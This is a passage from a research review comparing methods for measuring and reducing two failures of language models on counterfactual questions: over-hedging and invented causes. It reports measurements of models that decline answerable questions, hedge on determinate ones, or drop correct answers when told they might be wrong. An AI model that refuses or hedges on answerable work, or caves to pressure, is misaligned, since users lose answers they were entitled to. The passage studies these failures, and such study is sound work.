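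PRISM would be more useful for finding hallucination if, in its second step, the grader checked every cause the model cites against the story instead of against the model's own answer. The grader could do this because each case in CausalT5k is self-contained. This check would flag both the invented maintenance and the claim that only the guard had a key to the room, even though the claim about the key supports a correct answer. The grader would still have to allow reasonable background knowledge, such as the fact that alarms need power.

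### How reliable the graders are

Wang, Du and colleagues checked their automated grader, GPT-5.4, against human judgement and against another model. In three human audits, 89% to 92% of the arrows it had drawn were valid. Its final scores correlated with human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. When they repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the six models ranked in the same order and their scores changed by an average of 0.63 points. Claude scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than GPT-5.4 had, so there is no sign that the OpenAI grader favoured the OpenAI model.

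This is accurate enough to compare averages over 220 questions, but may not be accurate enough to diagnose a single reply. If about one arrow in ten is wrong, a reply with 20 arrows will contain about two errors, and either error could be mistaken for an invented cause. Sorting fabrications by type may be even harder, as it was for the grader in Dasu and colleagues' study of impossible programming requests.

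An automated grader may also judge the reasoning by the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on methods that score a model's written reasoning, using four benchmarks that included the environment and climate cases from CausalT5k. One test replaced each final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. The other deleted the final answer. A method that assessed the reasoning itself should have separated good from bad reasoning about as well as before, but the performance of several methods changed substantially.

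Zollicoffer and colleagues propose an alternative, TRACT, that ignores the final answer and looks for signs of unsettled reasoning in several replies to the same question. These signs include how much the replies differ in vocabulary and whether words like "perhaps" become more frequent as the reasoning goes on. TRACT held up better in both tests. But it counts increasing hedging as a sign of error, which would be a mistake on an open counterfactual. A model that becomes more tentative after noticing the timer is reasoning well, and TRACT might score it lower than a model that never noticed.

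A similar test could show whether a grader detects invented causes. The tester would take a correct reply about the alarm with no timer and write a second version that adds the claim about the guard's key. A good grader should flag only the second version. If the tester then changed the final answer in both versions from "silent" to "it depends", the grader should report over-hedging in both, but still report an invented cause only in the version with the key.

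### Why agreement is weak evidence

Some methods for detecting hallucination work by asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. They assume that a model's answers will vary if it is making them up but not if it has learned the correct one. This can catch unstable guesses. But a model that answers CONDITIONAL every time is consistent, so these methods miss paralysis. They also miss an invented cause that the model produces every time because it is the most natural way to fill the gap.

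Asking several models may not help, because they tend to invent the same things. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, such as a "Peterson interaction" in physics, and choose the "correct" answer to each question they wrote. All 13 then answered the questions without being told that the concepts were invented.

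When the models answered, they matched the chosen answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. In a second version, the model that wrote the question wrote a paragraph explaining the concept beforehand. The answering models never saw this paragraph, but they matched the chosen answer 86% of the time.

Clues in the wording explain some of this. The chosen answer was often the longest option, especially in the second version. The researchers guessed about 35% of the answers correctly in the first version and 55% in the second, so people could use some of the clues too, but the models did much better. When Zhou and colleagues removed the options and let GPT models answer freely, the models still agreed with the chosen answers more often than they would by chance, although GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched.

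Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency with invented stories, which are closer to counterfactual cases. For example, they asked models what message was hidden in an antique locket, without giving them the story. Models answered 84% of such questions and matched the chosen answer 54% of the time, or 58% if the question writer had first written out a story.

These results make agreement between models much weaker evidence that an answer is real. Suppose two models give the same answer 95% of the time when a question has a real answer. If they agreed on invented answers only 25% of the time, agreement would be almost four times as likely for a real answer as for an invented one. If they agree on invented answers 86% of the time, it is only about 1.1 times as likely, so a tester learns almost nothing from it.

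Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models agree mainly because their training data overlaps. If so, the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the WhatIfBench rankings is weaker support for PRISM than its agreement with human graders. Several of the older models, including the fairly large GPT-NeoX-20B, did little better than chance. The newest of the 13 models dates from June 2024, and current models may agree more often or less often.

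Disagreement is still useful because if a model gives five incompatible reasons why the timer didn't fire, at least four must be false. But if it gives the same reason five times, or five models all give that reason, a tester has to check whether it is in the story.

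## Whether curing one failure worsens the other

Chang's group holds that paralysis and hallucination need opposite corrections. A paralysed model has to learn to commit to an answer when the evidence is sufficient, while a hallucinating model needs constraints that stop it from answering when the evidence is insufficient. If so, developers who correct one failure may cause the other. A model trained to stop hedging about Bob's machine may also give a definite answer about the alarm whose timer nobody checked.

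A correction that only moves the threshold for answering will reduce one failure and worsen the other, but one that improves discrimination or helps the model recognise open questions can reduce both. Researchers have to test a correction on both determinate and open questions to find out which effect it has.

One model can do worse than another on both failures. Chang sorted the errors of five models on his counterfactual items. GPT-4-Turbo over-hedged or gave a fatalistic reply on 17% of the items and hallucinated on 3.5%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on 20% and 34%. These figures seem inconsistent with his other results, because he counts 10% of GPT-5.2's replies as too binary, but only 8% of its labels were anything other than CONDITIONAL. Comparing models also can't show whether correcting one failure in a single model worsens the other.

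### How Recursive Causal Audit works

Chang's own remedy, Recursive Causal Audit (RCA), needs no retraining. A language model acting as a judge reads each answer and decides whether the answering model must try again. The judge doesn't have the answer key, so it can only check how well the answer holds together:

1. **Completeness:** the answer contains every part that the instructions require.
2. **Internal consistency:** the parts agree. An answer fails if it blames a drug's high death rate on how ill the patients were, then leaves illness out of its list of causes.
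3. **Support for the label:** the final label follows from the explanation.
4. **Independence from hints:** if the user has pressed for a particular answer, the model has some other reason for giving it.

RCA asks for answers in three formats. The direct format is a label with a short justification. The structured format adds the main variables, a sketch of what causes what, and the assumptions behind the label. The audit-ready format also states what further evidence would change the label and what must stay the same in the imagined case.

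The model begins with the direct format and a prompt that describes it as a helpful, professional reasoner. After one failure, RCA switches to the structured format and a new persona, a "highly skeptical, rigorous reasoner" who must ignore the user's hints. From the third failure on, it requires the audit-ready format. Every new prompt includes the earlier answers and the judge's criticisms. If all five allowed attempts fail, RCA returns the one that drew the least serious criticism.

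Frontier models needed 1.8 retries per question on average, and GPT-3.5 needed 3.4. Each retry requires one more call to the model and one more to the judge. Chang says GPT-3.5 often couldn't produce a coherent explanation however many retries it was given, and he concludes that RCA can't supply causal knowledge that a model lacks.

### An over-hedged answer under audit

Suppose a model gives this answer about Bob's machine: "The button is the only thing in the story that makes it beep, but one can never be certain. CONDITIONAL." The answer fails the third check because its explanation supports VALID, not CONDITIONAL. The model tries again in the structured format. It lists the press and the beep, draws an arrow from the press to the beep, and assumes that nothing else triggers the machine. If it now answers VALID, the explanation and label match, and the judge passes the answer.

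If the model still answers CONDITIONAL because there might be a timer, the judge should object that the sketch doesn't contain a timer. The model can then drop the timer and answer VALID, or add the timer to its sketch and keep CONDITIONAL. Both answers are consistent, so the judge has no reason to prefer VALID.

GPT-5.2's actual reply was already consistent, because its explanation and its label both left the question open. Under the four checks, the judge should pass it on the first attempt. RCA can therefore correct a model that reasons to a definite answer and then hedges, but it isn't clear how it would correct one that takes remote possibilities too seriously.

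The judge would also pass a consistent fabrication. If a model adds the invented maintenance to its sketch of the alarm story, all the parts agree. Chang acknowledges that a model that "reasons incorrectly but consistently will pass the Judge". RCA is therefore better suited to catching paralysis than hallucination, though it will miss some cases of paralysis too.

A fifth check, like the change that would help PRISM find hallucinations, could compare each cause in the answer with the story. It would flag the hidden trigger in GPT-5.2's reply about Bob as well as the invented maintenance, so it might help with both failures. It would not help when people disagree about the ordinary reading of a story.

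### What the audit achieved

Chang reports that RCA lowered GPT-5.2's CONDITIONAL rate from 92%, though he gives the lower rate only in a chart, and that it moved the models he tested towards higher Utility and Safety. Both measures could rise while over-commitment got worse, since neither includes the open cases. Chang also doesn't compare hallucination rates with and without RCA. His results are evidence that RCA reduces hedging on counterfactuals, but they don't show whether it does so by moving the threshold or by improving the model's judgement.

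Chang didn't test the persona, the formats and the record of past criticism separately, so any of them might be responsible. Telling a model that its answer is wrong can also be enough to make it change the answer. In another of his experiments, on claims about interventions, the user told each model that its answer might be wrong, whether or not it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. GPT-5.2 abandoned only 13% of its right answers and corrected 65% of its wrong ones. Chang could measure how much the judge contributes by comparing RCA with a version that asks the model to try again without giving a reason.

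The most detailed figures for RCA come from 500 maths problems in which the user offered a hint that was sometimes wrong. GPT-5.1 never adopted a wrong hint with RCA, but adopted 8% to 11% of them under four other methods. However, it accepted only 88% of the correct hints with RCA, compared with all of them under the other methods. Chang says that when the model rejected a correct hint, it solved the problem independently, which mostly just required extra computation. Overall accuracy was 90.5% with RCA, compared with 84% to 86% under the other methods.

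A stricter judge may also reject sound reasoning. On 100 harder problems, GPT-5.1 got 87% right with GPT-3.5 as its judge and 79% with GPT-5.1 as its judge. This difference could be due to chance, and it almost disappeared on the larger set.

### Paying a model to abstain

The effects of constraints on hallucination have been easier to measure, because researchers can count the right answers that models stop giving under each one. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. A model with confidence c has an expected score of 2c − 1 for answering, which is higher than the score for abstaining only if c is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

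Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. The counts are calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 45 | 52 | 3 |
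| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

I-CALM removed 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones. The plain instruction removed more wrong answers, but also about half the right ones. For the last row, the researchers ranked the model's answers by its stated confidence and kept as many as I-CALM had given. This worked slightly better than I-CALM, so for GPT-5 mini the prompt moved the threshold for answering without making the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

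I-CALM did better than a confidence threshold with the other two models. Zong and colleagues measure the quality of abstention as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. They report an average gain of 28.7% on this measure, with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini and gains of 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% for Llama 3 8B. The benefit may therefore be largest for models whose stated confidence poorly predicts whether their answers are right.

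The models' choices to answer or abstain didn't match the scoring rules very closely. If GPT-5 mini had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, over 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64.5% were. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 made almost no difference, much as Wang and colleagues found in RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a larger effect, reducing the share of wrong answers from 42% to 29% and the share of right answers that the model kept from 90% to 68%. The model still answered some questions at that reward, although abstaining on all of them would have earned the most points.

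Zong and colleagues tested only factual questions with known answers. Anyone who adapts I-CALM to counterfactuals should give the 0.4 points only for "I don't know", because giving them for CONDITIONAL would reward over-hedging.

### Blocking answers with little support

Some systems check an answer before the user sees it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines an instruction to abstain with a gate that can block the model's answer. The gate uses three measures, each between 0 and 1:

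- **Agreement:** how often three attempts at the question give the same answer.
- **Stability:** how closely the answer matches the one the model gives to a reworded question.
- **Coverage:** how many of the answer's main words appear in the text supplied with the question.

The gate averages these, subtracts the average from 1, and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55.

Hintsanen tested it on 50 factual questions, ten each of five kinds, with three older OpenAI models. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o never hallucinated, but each wrongly declined one of the ten answerable questions. With the gate alone, they answered all ten. But on seven of the ten questions where two sources contradicted each other, they picked one source and gave its answer as fact.

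The gate missed these errors because the models were consistent. Agreement was at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and coverage at least 0.26, so the score was at most 1 − 1.39/3, or about 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

The combined system declines a question if either the model or the gate would decline it. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, it produced the same results as the instruction alone, including the wrongly declined question. For GPT-3.5, it reduced hallucinations from three in 50 to two, a small gain given that the system needs about 22 model calls per question.

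The gate looks more useful in a second test, where Hintsanen asked 100 questions without any supporting text. The instruction made GPT-3.5 decline 62 of them, and the gate blocked its answers to all 100. However, this test counts every answer as a hallucination, including true ones drawn from the model's training data, so a paralysed model would get a perfect score.

The combined system can turn answers into refusals but not refusals into answers, so it can't cure paralysis. It could also let the invented maintenance through if the model invented it every time, since much of the wording would come from the story. Hintsanen suggests letting the gate overrule a refusal when an answer has very strong support. That might have allowed an answer to the wrongly declined question, but it could also let through fabrications the model would otherwise have withheld. Hintsanen didn't test this version,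 and didn't test any version on counterfactuals.

### Learning which answers to show

The best evidence that a remedy can reduce errors without losing right answers comes from a system that learns which answers to trust. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of improving Qwen3-14B on factual questions. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to abstain. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate the chance that a proposed answer to a question is right.

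They compared the selector with a method that takes less compute: it asks the original model whether its answer is true, then recalibrates its confidence. Both methods evaluated the same proposed answers. The table averages results on the TriviaQA question set over confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The counts are again calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong |
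|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 |
| Best version trained by reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 |

The selector gave almost 11 more right answers per 100 questions than recalibrated confidence did, with no more wrong ones, which moving a threshold can't achieve. It raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 by changing the order in which answers are ranked, while recalibration changes only the confidence figures. Much of the gain in right answers came at the stricter threshold, where the recalibrated method answered only two of 2,000 questions.

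The results for reinforcement learning varied too much between training runs to show which version was best. Part of the difficulty may be that the training compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earned 0.15 points, a wrong answer lost 0.85 and abstaining earned nothing. If the model abstains in none of its responses to a question, raising the threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same and the model learns nothing from the higher penalty.

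The selector, which Terven and colleagues had calibrated only on TriviaQA, was less successful on questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. It still ranked answers better than the original model did, but 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, and its average score was below that of a system that never answers. A selector for counterfactuals would probably need its own training examples, including open cases. It would also need more than one proposed answer, because if the model produces only CONDITIONAL for Bob's machine, the selector can reject that label but can't replace it with VALID.

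### Pressure to commit

Telling a model to be direct is the simplest remedy for paralysis. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), by a high-school student, reports an experiment with 100 questions, three models and three levels of insistence. The gentlest prompts invited caveats, and the firmest read: "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini graded the hedging in each of the 900 replies from 0 to 4.

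On questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work, average hedging fell from 2.38 with the gentlest prompt to 0.43 with the firmest. It was 1.59 with no added wording, so part of the fall occurred because the gentlest prompt invited hedging. On factual questions, the models hardly hedged even without a firm prompt. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether eating meat is ethical, it answered no, then added that leaving out the qualifications had been misleading.

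The experiment measured style, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra directness was justified. On questions of opinion, it often won't be. A demand for a straight answer gives the model no new information, so it should move the threshold for answering without changing discrimination. The side effects depend heavily on the model. In De and Pavuluri's pain experiment, Llama 3.1 8B confidently fabricated answers in most trials when pressured to answer, but GPT-5.2 almost never did.

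Training can also push models towards committing to an answer. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models were more accurate on questions with answers, but they abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. They often made up the missing information, even in mathematics, where their reasoning is usually strongest.

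When one of these models, s1.1, reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. RCA can correct the reverse gap in a hedging model, and RCA's third check might catch this one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

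The team also tested Tülu 3 models saved at successive stages of training and found that the stages affected abstention differently. The early stages, which used examples of good replies and human preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question but worsened it on questions whose accompanying text lacks a necessary fact, which are the closest to open counterfactuals. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention overall.

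*AbstentionBench* reports that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. Paralysis could still increase even if precision holds steady. Suppose a model faces 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and it declines 50 of the first kind and 5 of the second. If a new prompt raises these figures to 80 and 8, precision stays at 91%, but the model wrongly declines three more questions. *AbstentionBench* doesn't test counterfactual reasoning like the alarm stories, so it doesn't show how the prompt would affect them.

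### Working through the causes

Step-by-step causal reasoning could reduce both failures, because it keeps a model to the causes in the story and makes it work out their consequences. Chen and colleagues designed a method of this kind, called CoIn, for the made-up causal chains in CounterBench. It adds a first and a last step to Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. In the alarm story whose log shows that the timer didn't fire, the five steps would go as follows:

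1. **Extraction:** list the stated links and facts, without adding any. The press and the timer can each set off the alarm, the guard pressed the button, and the timer didn't fire.
2. **Abduction:** nothing is left to infer, because the log shows what the timer did.
3. **Intervention:** change the press to no press.
4. **Forward inference:** follow the links. Nothing sets off the alarm, so it stays silent.
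5. **Backtracking:** check the chain, and return to an earlier step if something doesn't fit.

With CoIn, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 89.9% of CounterBench questions correctly, compared with 68.0% using an ordinary prompt and 71.0% using an earlier step-by-step method. Its accuracy with CoIn was lowest on questions where a third event affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, at 74.5%, compared with 58.5% using the earlier method.

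CoIn improves the reasoning itself, since a model can't reach 90% on CounterBench just by committing to an answer more often. CoIn's first step should also discourage invented causes and help with Bob's machine, since the only link in his story runs from the button to the beep.

The open version of the alarm story would be a harder test. If nobody knows whether the timer fired, the second step leaves its state unspecified, and the fourth should give a different result for each possibility. CounterBench only has yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't test whether a model using CoIn would report both results or guess the timer's state. Chen and colleagues have shown that the method improves answers to counterfactuals that have a definite answer, but not that models using it still hedge when they should.

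### Answering with a condition or a range

A model can give a conditional answer instead of a flat answer or a refusal. For the alarm with the unchecked timer, it can answer, "It would have stayed silent if the timer hadn't fired, and sounded if it had." Each half is a definite counterfactual that a tester can mark right or wrong. "It depends" would earn no marks, because it doesn't state what would happen in either case. A claim about maintenance would lose marks, because the story doesn't mention maintenance.

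The model can give the qualified "no" about Bob's machine and the range of probabilities for the patient in the 70/40 trial without a lower threshold, because in both replies it claims no more than the evidence supports. It does need to recognise which conditions matter.

A model without that ability could still fail in both directions. It might over-hedge in more detail, answering that the alarm would have stayed silent unless there was a second guard, a faulty wire or an earthquake. It might also attach a caution to a fabrication, like the programming models in Dasu and colleagues' study that produced a warning that a package might not exist and then wrote code for it anyway.

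RCA's audit-ready format comes close to this approach, because the model must say what evidence would change its label. Chang didn't measure that format's effect separately. Researchers could test conditional answers on matched pairs of stories, one determinate and one open, and score whether the model gets each branch right. They should also count conditions that the story gives no reason to raise. Otherwise, a model could score well by adding the same list of caveats to every answer.
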